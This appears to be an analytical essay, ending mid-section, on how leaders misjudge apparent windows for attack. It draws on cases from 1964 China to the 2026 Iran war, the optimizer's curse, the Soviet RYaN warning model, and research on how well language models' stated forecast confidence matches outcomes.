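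On the first day of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian troops landed at an airport outside Kyiv, but Ukrainian forces kept them from using it to fly in reinforcements. The Ukrainian government did not collapse as Moscow had expected, and by early April the Russians had left the area. Lebow lists the invasion among the clear cases of miscalculation. Correctly predicting that a war will start is no evidence of being right about how it will go. American intelligence forecast the invasion months ahead, but American officials then made much the same error as Moscow about what would follow, warning that Kyiv might fall in a few days.

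### The American decision not to strike China

In 1963 and 1964 the United States considered destroying China's nuclear programme before China could test a bomb. The programme depended on a few plants and a test site, which China could not protect well from American bombers. The window would close with the first test. President Kennedy took the danger seriously enough to have his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out in July 1963 whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help with an attack or at least tolerate one. Khrushchev showed no interest.

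The main dissenter was Robert Johnson, a State Department planner who studied how much a Chinese bomb would change in the spring of 1964. He thought it would change too little to justify the risks of a strike, since China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have strong reasons not to use the weapon. He also doubted that the United States had found all the plants, and thought a strike might only delay the program by some years. In September President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let the test go ahead than attack without provocation.

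They were right to distrust the intelligence. An official estimate in August had put the test after the end of the year, but it took place on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used enriched uranium from a plant that the Americans did not think was ready. A raid that autumn would have relied on a mistaken understanding of the programme.

Within eight years, Richard Nixon was in Beijing and Mao had gone, as Betts puts it, from a dire threat to "a tacit ally against the Soviet Union". Nobody in 1964 could have forecast that, but the decision required the advisers to see only that waiting was less terrible than it looked.

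### The attack on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The fullest account of how President Trump decided to attack is a New York Times reconstruction, also published in The Irish Times as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026). It is unusually detailed on the questions relevant here, but it relies on anonymous interviews, and people who speak after a war has begun to go badly have an interest in appearing to have warned against it.

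On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Trump in the White House Situation Room that Iran was ripe for regime change. His team said that a few weeks of bombing could destroy Iran's missile programme. They said the government would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and was unlikely to do much damage to American interests in the region. They added that an uprising might follow. Netanyahu argued that waiting would be worse because Iran was building missiles faster and would soon have its nuclear programme beyond reach. According to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, senior American aides also told Trump that Iran was at its weakest in decades.

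American intelligence analysts assessed the Israeli case overnight, dividing it into four parts: killing the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei; crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours; a popular uprising; and a new secular government. They judged the first two achievable and the last two detached from reality. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called the regime-change scenarios "farcical".

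This is very close to the exercise that the president with the radar page needed, but it did not stop the war. Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem", and The Irish Times reports that his decision no longer depended on regime change. Breaking a plan into parts also lets a leader drop the weakest parts and treat the rest as the plan.

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, warned that a long campaign against Iran would drain American stocks of missile interceptors and that securing the Strait of Hormuz would be very hard. Trump assumed that Iran would give in before either became a problem. Vice-President JD Vance, who was the most opposed, told associates that no amount of military expertise could predict how a regime would retaliate when its survival was at stake. According to Ynet, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told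 Trump that killing Khamenei could bring a more hardline government to power, and that Iran would probably close the strait and strike American forces and allies.

Other considerations favoured an attack. Iran had reacted weakly when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in January 2026 American commandos had seized Venezuela's president without losing anyone. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said at the last meeting that they would have to deal with Iran eventually and might as well do it now.

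A shorter window within the larger one finally set the date. In late February, intelligence showed that Khamenei and other leaders would soon meet above ground, in daylight. Trump's negotiators had just told him that a nuclear agreement might be possible but would take months. The tactical opportunity would last only hours, and Netanyahu urged Trump to move fast. Trump therefore ended the diplomatic process, giving the order 22 minutes before the military's deadline.

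The opening strikes killed Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the government did not fall. Trump had said the war would be over within six weeks. Ynet reports that by late August the war had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members and wounded another 756 Americans, and that Trump was considering declaring victory without the nuclear agreement he had wanted. Two rounds of diplomacy had brought only pauses in the fighting, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). By 23 November, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled despite a memorandum signed in June, the two sides were still striking each other, the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was claiming to have attacked ships in the strait.

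The strike on the leadership worked, but the forecast about retaliation was wrong. Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that this was not an intelligence failure, because the analysts had warned the president and he preferred to listen to people who told him he could act. That seems right about the uprising, the new government and the strait. But the analysts were wrong to think the United States could cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nine months later Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the strait.

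### Whether AI bore on the decision to attack Iran

O'Connor's headline suggests that it did, but the article's evidence is about targeting. Maven helped the Americans hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems had largely done what their designers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that they are built to produce as many valuable targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. In his view, leaders confused speed and scale with winning.

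The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, says this use came during the strikes on Iran, while the Soufan Center (2026) places it in the lead-up. The timing matters because a simulation could have shaped what generals told the president if it was run in January, but not if it was run in March. No public source describes the simulations' results or shows that anyone took them to the White House.

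The reconstruction of the Situation Room meetings does not mention AI. The estimates came from Israeli intelligence, American analysts with long experience of Iran, and generals. Some of those people may have used a language model to draft or check their work, and the reporters may not have asked. Feldstein's point suggests that AI could also have added to the overconfidence indirectly, because a president who hears that his forces can hit 1,000 targets in a day may expect a short war. That is plausible, but Trump's advisers traced the confidence to the commando raid in Venezuela and Iran's feeble response the previous June. On the public record, the overconfidence about Iran's weakness came from people, although AI helped carry out the attack.

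### Why famous failures are a poor sample

Pearl Harbor, the Iran–Iraq War and the invasion of Ukraine are famous partly because they went wrong for the attackers. To learn how often leaders misjudge windows, researchers would need four groups of cases: real windows that leaders used, real ones they passed up, false ones they acted on, and false ones they ignored. Historians know most about the false windows that led to war.

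An article in Military Strategy Magazine lists three conditions that have tempted states into preventive war since ancient Greece: shifting power, fear of the future, and strong voices warning of a terrible fate. All three were present in Washington in 1964. Such conditions may usually end in a memo and a decision to wait, but someone who studied only wars would miss those cases and conclude that the conditions lead to war.

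The surviving documents are also a biased sample. Scholars can read what Japan's leaders said in 1941 and what Saddam told his generals because both regimes later lost wars and the victors took their papers. Governments that gambled and won have kept more of their records secret. Bad reasoning that failed is therefore better documented than good reasoning, or than bad reasoning that succeeded by luck.

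Famous successes can mislead just as badly. Saddam copied the Israeli air raid, which had worked because the target aircraft were exposed, but the aircraft he attacked were not. Trump's advisers had watched him take large risks and succeed, and by the end none of them tried to stop him. Two recent successes give a leader very little evidence about how a third, different war will go. If each had a 60 per cent chance of success, both would succeed more than a third of the time.

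None of this justifies optimism. The win rates count successes as well as failures, and even the highest modern rate in the table is two wins in three for the initiator. But the rates cover wars that governments chose to fight, presumably because they thought the odds were good. They are therefore a sensible starting point for a leader who is about to attack, but they can't show how often a report of weakness is false.

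### The errors that need no machine

In most of these cases the attacker knew the enemy's forces fairly well but misjudged its politics. Iraq in 1980, Russia in 2022 and Israel in 2026 all mistook an unpopular government for a weak one. The attack then changed what people in the target country wanted, so prewar evidence was a poor guide to how they would then behave, and better satellites would not have helped much.

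Leaders also planned the first stage of a war in detail but hardly planned the rest. Lebow finds that they routinely think no further than that stage and often have no alternative if it falters. Caine kept asking Trump's advisers, "And then what?", which was hard to answer with the kind of evidence that filled the briefings. Trump also tended to treat one statement as canceling another. When Caine described a serious difficulty and then mentioned the large supply of precision bombs, Trump seemed to think the bombs had solved it.

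Leaders gave the danger of waiting the least scrutiny, although it often determined their decision. Officials who claimed that war was bound to come, or that the enemy would soon be out of reach, rarely had to defend the claim as they would a count of missiles. Betts thinks leaders can almost never be certain of such claims. Scott Silverstone says in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War* (2019) that in the vast majority of past cases, the attacker left behind hostility and a desire for revenge, which created the greater danger it had hoped to prevent.

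Computers had little to do with these judgments, although the Soviet Union was using a computer model, RYaN, to assess the balance of power in the 1980s. Psychologists have since measured the same overconfidence in officials working without computers. Lebow concludes that most miscalculations come more from unexamined assumptions than from missing information or poor procedure. The China case supports him, since most of the officials who favoured a strike were asking how easily the United States could destroy the plants, while Robert Johnson asked what would happen if it left them alone.

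## Why scanning many indicators finds windows that are not there

A staff working by hand might compare three or four possible dates for an attack. Software can compare hundreds, check thousands of possible signs of weakness and repeat the search every night. The more candidates a tool examines, the more likely it is that the best-looking one ranks first because of a chance error in its favor. This adds a source of overconfidence unrelated to a leader's character or politics.

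### The best-looking of 20 dates

Suppose the president's staff ask an AI system to estimate the chance of success for an attack on each of 20 dates. The true chance is 40 per cent on every date. The system's errors average zero, are independent, and follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of its estimates fall between 30 and 50 per cent. If the staff bring the president the date with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be about 59 per cent.

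The largest of 20 draws from a normal curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate here would average 58.7 per cent (40 + 1.87 × 10). The president who put the loss from waiting at 10 needed a chance of success above 56 per cent to prefer an attack. The search has therefore made a bad bet look acceptable, even though the system assessed every date without bias.

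| Dates compared | Average estimate for the best-looking date | Chance that at least one estimate is above 56% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | 48% | 16% |
| 10 | 55% | 43% |
| 20 | 59% | 68% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99% |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it is general. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. If the estimates are right on average, the truly best option's overestimate averages zero, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors. The chosen option's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and in practice it averages more.

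Bidders at auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope. The winning bids totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

The curse weakens when some options are better than others, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. For three equally good options, the average overestimate is 0.85 of a standard deviation. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart. The original paper gave much lower figures for options that differ, 0.22 and 0.05, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced to a simulation error.

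Shared errors weaken the curse too. If all 20 estimates depend on one assumption about the neighbour's repair crews, a mistake in that assumption raises or lowers every estimate together and gives no date an advantage. If half the variance of the errors were common to all the dates, the highest estimate would average about 53 per cent instead of 59. But the shared mistake would still affect every estimate, and comparing the dates would not reveal it.

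Uneven information makes the curse worse. *Decision System Engineering* reports that six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3 per cent, about four times the expected number. A few good or bad pupils can move a small school's average a long way, so small schools are overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. Suppose the system's error is 5 points for ten of the president's dates and 15 points for the other ten. The top date will then come from the second group more than nine times in ten. Similarly, a ranking of an adversary's regions by apparent weakness would tend to put the least observed regions at the top.

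### Correcting the estimate

Companies that test many versions of a product have measured the size of this effect. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the instructions for a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, they tested new versions on real users and adopted the best performer if it beat the current version. The uncorrected results implied a 29.4 per cent rise in the share of users who returned the next day. After a correction for picking winners, the rise was 13.2 per cent. The company's overall figures showed a rise of 13.7 per cent over the same period, although other changes to the app may have contributed.

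Statisticians call the correction shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average:

corrected estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true chance of success across comparable dates, τ is the standard deviation of those true chances, and σ is the standard deviation of the system's errors. In the example the dates are all equally good, so τ and w are both zero, and the corrected estimate for every date is 40 per cent. If τ were 5 points, w would be 0.2, and an estimate of 59 per cent would fall to about 44. τ would have to be about 23 points for that estimate to stay above the president's break-even point of 56.

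Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues tested the method in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), using 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Shrinking the first results with this formula cut the average error in predicting the second results by 12 per cent. The reduction was 21 per cent with a version that shrinks extreme results less. In their simulations, the plain formula did worse when they gave it the wrong average. When very large effects were much more common than the formula assumed, it could do worse than no correction.

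If m, τ and σ are right, the formula works however many dates the system compared. It doesn't correct for staff running the same date through the system 20 times and passing on only the most favourable answer. That needs a separate correction, which matters for language models because their answers can differ between runs.

Meta could estimate the spread of true effects from its past experiments, but no war staff has a comparable record. The staff might base m on the win rate of states that began wars after 1945, which is about a third. Finding σ would require comparing many earlier estimates with what happened. There is hardly any evidence for estimating τ. Ben-Haim objects to this kind of remedy in general on the same grounds, that it is unclear where the required probabilities should come from.

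How much the correction matters depends on the decision. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several methods in *Valuing Winners* and found none that was best for every purpose. Uncorrected estimates worked well for choosing among options, but they were often poor predictions of how well the chosen option would do. A president who had already decided to attack on one of the 20 dates could therefore choose the date with the highest estimate. But deciding whether to attack at all requires comparing that estimate with the break-even point, and the uncorrected 59 per cent is badly misleading for that comparison.

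When some estimates are more reliable than others, the correction can also change which date looks best. Suppose m is 40 and the true chances vary by 10 points. One date's estimate of 60, with an error of 15, shrinks to 46, while another's estimate of 55, with an error of 5, shrinks only to 52.

### False alarms when real windows are rare

A tool might instead watch one adversary each month and raise an alarm when it detects a window. Suppose real windows exist in 2 per cent of months, and the tool catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other months. In 1,000 months, it would catch 18 of the 20 real windows and wrongly flag 98 of the 980 months without one. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16 per cent, would be right.

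The developer could truthfully tell the president that the tool detects nine windows in ten. That figure doesn't account for false alarms, but the president might take it to mean that an alarm is 90 per cent likely to be right.

Catching every real window would raise the share of correct alarms only from 16 to 17 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise that share to 65 per cent. But a rate that low is hard to verify. Over 25 years without a real window, a tool with a 1 per cent rate would produce about three false alarms, too few to distinguish it reliably from a tool with a 2 per cent rate. The 2 per cent frequency of real windows is an assumption. If windows existed in 10 per cent of months, half of the original tool's alarms would be correct.

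An alarm is still a good reason to look more closely, because it raises the probability of a real window from 2 per cent to 16. A second alarm from a tool with the same error rates would raise it to 62 per cent if the two tools' errors were independent. Extra alarms add much less evidence if the tools draw on the same sensors, or if several AI models agree because they learned from the same texts.

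Watching more indicators produces more coincidences. Suppose a system follows 50 indicators, and each looks abnormal by chance in 2 per cent of months. If they are independent, at least one will look abnormal in 64 per cent of months. Three or more will look abnormal in the same month 8 per cent of the time, or about once a year.

The air-defence page rested on three signs: fewer radar emissions, radar vehicles at a depot and a burst of orders for spare parts. If the staff had named these three in advance as the signature of an outage, all three would appear together by chance in only one month in 125,000. But if the system picked them out of 50 because they looked odd at the same time, the coincidence is unremarkable. Someone can nearly always find an explanation afterwards that connects three oddities, such as a software changeover. A president needs to know whether the system was set to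 detect this pattern before it appeared.

### Missing, outdated and false inputs

These calculations assume that the staff know how large the errors are. Staff will usually underestimate the errors, because a system can't measure the effect of what it leaves out. The system will fit its estimates to things that are easy to count, such as radars, trucks and orders for parts. Soldiers' willingness to fight is hard to measure, and nobody can update a figure for it every night, so it will affect the result without appearing in the data.

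Suppose the staff think the system's error is 10 points, but the missing factors make it 20. The system's estimate for the best-looking of the 20 equally good dates will then average 77 per cent. If the staff believed that the true chances varied by 10 points, shrinkage based on the wrong error would lower that estimate only to about 58 per cent, which is still above the break-even point. With the right error, the same formula would give 47 per cent.

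Past data may also come from different conditions. The system matched the neighbour's radar pattern to a software changeover that had happened once before. If that changeover took place in a quiet year, the engineers may have worked normal hours. In a crisis they might work through the night, switch old radars back on or borrow equipment from an ally. The system cannot estimate from one earlier case how much a crisis would shorten the ten days.

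An adversary can also change the data on purpose. Radar crews who fear an attack may switch off their sets to hide them, which reduces emissions just as a breakdown would. Or the neighbour might fake an outage to draw aircraft into an ambush. If it did so in 5 per cent of the months without a real window, and the tool flagged every fake, the share of correct alarms would fall from 16 per cent to 11 per cent. Tests on old data would not reveal this, because the neighbour had no reason to fool a tool it didn't know about. The fakes would also be the most dangerous alarms to act on, because the neighbour would be ready for the attack.

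### RYaN, the Soviet warning model

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer model that had several of these weaknesses. The most detailed official account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released it in 2015 but withheld some passages.

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the RYaN model in the mid-1970s to detect a window of Soviet vulnerability that might tempt the United States to strike first. It began running the model in 1979. The name, which the review spells VRYAN, comes from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

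The program's database held 40,000 weighted elements. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, though they preferred 70. Below 40, they considered it dangerously inferior. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

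Nobody could have tested whether an attack became likely at the danger line of 40, because no state had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power. The weights reportedly reflected what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. Labour and raw materials mattered a great deal in a war that lasted years, but would have mattered much less in a half-hour missile exchange.

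The Soviet Union may still have been falling behind, as the score indicated. American simulations that the board consulted suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. The weakest part of the reasoning was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Counting missiles and factories could not test that assumption, and the United States had not attacked in the early 1950s, when its nuclear lead was much greater.

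The board suspected that a numerical score appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. The National Security Archive, an American research group, cites an article about a possibly related computerised Soviet method for comparing world forces. The article called the method's results "highly objective, empirically provable".

### How collectors supplied what Moscow asked for

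RYaN was also the name of a worldwide search for signs of an American attack. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study published by the CIA, the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. That May, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered civilian and military intelligence to look for evidence of it. Fischer thinks it is still unclear what prompted the order, so the computer's estimate may not have caused it.

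The officers had to watch for a wide range of signs. According to the board, Moscow asked about the president's airborne headquarters, the flow of money and gold on Wall Street, and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. From 1983 the KGB's foreign stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

In the London station, none of the political officers who worked on RYaN believed an attack was imminent. Two of them complained to the station chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports on Western military preparations to satisfy Moscow's demands. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later called the exercise "a burdensome waste of time". He still set up a special staff and a round-the-clock situation centre for it, because he thought these orders,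 like any others, were not open to discussion.

When headquarters demands signs of an attack, the number of reports depends mainly on how hard the stations look. Reports from Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak officers could seem to confirm one another, although all three services were responding to requests from Moscow. A modern system that counted alarming reports would have the same flaw unless its data included the orders that prompted them. The declassified passages don't show how much of London's reporting reached the computer model, so the search's effect on the model's score is uncertain.

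Some of the other information was wrong. Warsaw Pact sources thought that the Pershing II, a missile that NATO deployed in West Germany from late 1983, could fly 2,500 kilometres and hit targets around Moscow, so Soviet planners expected about eight minutes' warning of a strike on the city. The missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow.

Fischer describes American naval and air operations near Soviet borders, beginning in February 1981, that used concealment and deception to defeat Soviet early-warning systems. The FBI told the board that American agencies had sometimes given double agents material that Soviet analysts could read as evidence of plans for a first strike. These operations may have given the United States a military advantage, but they also left Soviet analysts with fewer reliable signs that no attack was coming.

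### The dispute over how close RYaN came to causing war

The argument centres on Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons. The board found that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It believed the American officers in charge of the exercise reduced the danger by not responding to the alert, though they decided this on instinct, without guidance about what the alert might mean.

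American intelligence had taken the opposite view in two 1984 estimates. It concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and it dismissed most of their statements as propaganda. One of its arguments was that Soviet forces as a whole had not moved to combat readiness. The board replied that the evidence had never justified such a firm conclusion. It called its own version a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence.

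Fischer also thinks the fear was genuine. He reads the KGB's demand for very early warning as a sign that Soviet commanders planned to destroy the Pershings before NATO could launch them. But he considers talk at the time of a march towards war exaggerated, because the superpowers were in no crisis with each other that was likely to escalate to nuclear war.

Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, rejects the idea that RYaN set off a panic. He argues that the project was "nowhere near operational" at the time of Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. This is hard to reconcile with the board's account of monthly reports from 1979, unless a working computer model existed well before the wider warning system was ready. Both accounts could be partly right, since ageing leaders in Moscow may have feared an attack while the officers who monitored NATO saw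 an ordinary exercise.

The claim that the model itself nearly caused a war has less support. One line in the board's review describes the Soviet Union attacking within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but the words before it are blacked out, so readers can't tell who claimed this or how firmly. The board said it was not clear how much the model influenced the Politburo, and it found no military plans tied to the scores.

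## How well language models' stated confidence matches outcomes

Researchers can test a language model's probabilities, unlike RYaN's danger line, by asking the model about many events and comparing its answers with the results. In 2025 and 2026 they did this for elections, company news, football matches and many other subjects, but not for an adversary's air defences.

### Three measures of a forecaster

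Suppose the president's staff record ten forecasts an AI system made about the neighbour's military. The system gave five events a probability of 0.9, and three of them happened. It gave the other five a probability of 0.2, and one happened.

Expected calibration error compares probabilities with outcomes group by group. In the 0.9 group, 60 per cent of the events happened, a gap of 0.3. In the 0.2 group, 20 per cent happened, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.15. The measure doesn't show whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

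The Brier score is the average squared distance between each probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The system scores 0.245, barely better than always answering 0.5, mostly because two events to which it gave a probability of 0.9 did not happen.

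A forecaster should also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Researchers measure this by comparing every event that happened with every one that didn't, and calculating how often the forecaster gave the event that happened a higher probability, with ties counting as half. This figure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
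|---|---|---|---|
| The system, with its 0.9s and 0.2s | 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.71 |
| Someone who gives every event 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| The system, with each 0.9 changed to 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The person who answers 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated, because four of the ten events happened, but doesn't help predict which four. Changing the system's 0.9s to 0.6s removes its calibration error without changing its ranking of the events. Staff with a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes can therefore correct an overconfident system's numbers, but rescaling them can't make the system better at identifying which events will happen.

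Confidence in an answer also differs from the probability of an event. Dai, Teehan and colleagues point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) that a perfect system could answer every mathematics problem with complete certainty, while even a perfect forecaster might have to give a future event a probability of 0.6. Many studies of overconfidence use questions that already have answers, so their results don't necessarily apply to forecasts.

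### Overconfidence at the top of the scale

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model its developer had trained for forecasting. They gave it 302 questions with related news articles and collected ten answers to each. Answers to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 were right 70 per cent of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44 per cent. Its probabilities below 0.5 were nearly correct. The gaps of 23 and 31 points are more than twice the ten-point error that was enough to make a bad attack look worthwhile in the calculation comparing striking with waiting.

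They also trained a small program to predict, from the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, whether that answer would be right. The program's predictions had an expected calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. They were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with both AUROCs at about 0.76. Because the researchers had fitted the program to questions with known outcomes, a simple correction of the stated probabilities, fitted the same way, might have done nearly as well.

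The readout also worked on two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It cut the calibration error from 0.287 to 0.054 in GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 in GLM-4.5-Air. In GLM-4.5-Air it was also clearly better at identifying the right answers, so that model's stated confidence left out some useful information inside the model.

Eternis-Forecaster did worst on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed from its training questions. Its stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.587 on these questions, so a high probability barely indicated a right answer. This result is the most relevant to the president's needs, but the model is far smaller than the leading ones.

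Larger models were overconfident too. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five leading models of late 2025 on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The events took place after the models' training data ended. When the models stated more than 90 per cent confidence, their error rates ranged from 15 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 32 per cent (Qwen3-235B). A well-calibrated model would be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time.

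Nel's most striking result, a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, is doubtful. The instructions asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50 per cent only once. It had apparently reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, so the scoring treated a confident, correct "no" as a confident, wrong "yes". The same error probably worsened the calibration scores of every model except Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers and probabilities were consistent. This problem also undermines Nel's conclusion that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. A staff could make the same mistake with a page that gives "confidence: 95 per cent" without making clear what the figure refers to.

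Claude's results are easier to trust. Its calibration error was 0.120, and only 14 of the 20 events to which it gave a probability above 90 per cent happened. Its Brier score of 0.227 was slightly better than the 0.24 from answering 40 per cent to every question. Only six questions in the sample were about world affairs, and Claude got three right.

### Hard questions, easy questions and football

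A model's overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, following a preregistered plan. On average the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and at spotting invented answers, but underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension.

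To vary only the difficulty of the question, the team gave the models a person's sex and current age and had them guess the person's age at death, then state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance comes from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2 per cent on average, when the true chance was 9.6 per cent. Across all margins, the models built to reason at length stated an average of 53.5 per cent, close to the true 54.2 per cent, while the ordinary chat models stated 66.5 per cent when the true chance was 52.8 per cent.

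Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. The simplest explanation is that confidence responds only partly to difficulty, so it falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. If that holds for military forecasts, a model would be most overconfident about the hardest links in the president's chain, such as retaliation and the war aim.

Results were more favourable for football forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of that summer's World Cup before they were played. Outcomes the models rated 60 per cent likely happened about 60 per cent of the time. Their confidence was off in some probability ranges, but they were not consistently overconfident. The best model, using web search two hours before kick-off, matched the bookmakers, scoring 0.497 to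 their 0.498 on the three-outcome Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2.

The researchers measured calibration on the average of the seven models' probabilities, which could hide opposite errors in individual models. Football is also unusually well suited to forecasting because teams play often, the rules don't change during a match, and bookmakers publish odds. With web search on, the models' written reasons mentioned markets or odds 60 percentage points more often than without it, so some of their calibration may have come from those sources.

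The seven models' forecasts were also highly correlated (0.943 on average). Averaging the forecasts improved on a typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047, so agreement among the seven added little evidence.

### Where the best systems stand against expert forecasters

Most of these studies tested single models, many of them small or outdated. The strongest forecasting systems combine several models that search the news and check one another's reasoning, and these systems have improved quickly.

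The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

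Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and worked largely alone, although they normally work in teams. Few of the questions concern new geopolitical crises or problems with little data. A system could also do well by copying the market prices it saw. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

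The copying problem affects people as well. In August, the pseudonymous Dominus calculated in *The Copier Line* (2026) that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten the market prices they were given. A secret question about a neighbour's radars would have no market price to copy.

The forecasting platform Metaculus tests AI systems against live opponents and hides the professionals' forecasts from the systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents held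 five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer cup in August.

The best AI systems therefore forecast about as well as the best people on public questions that resolve within weeks or months. Their average scores make severe miscalibration overall unlikely, but don't show how often forecasts above 90 per cent come true. The scores also don't cover the general-purpose models an officer might use. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that these models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

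### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also answer a factual question that it should have declined, which hides the gap in its knowledge. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often this happens. Among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

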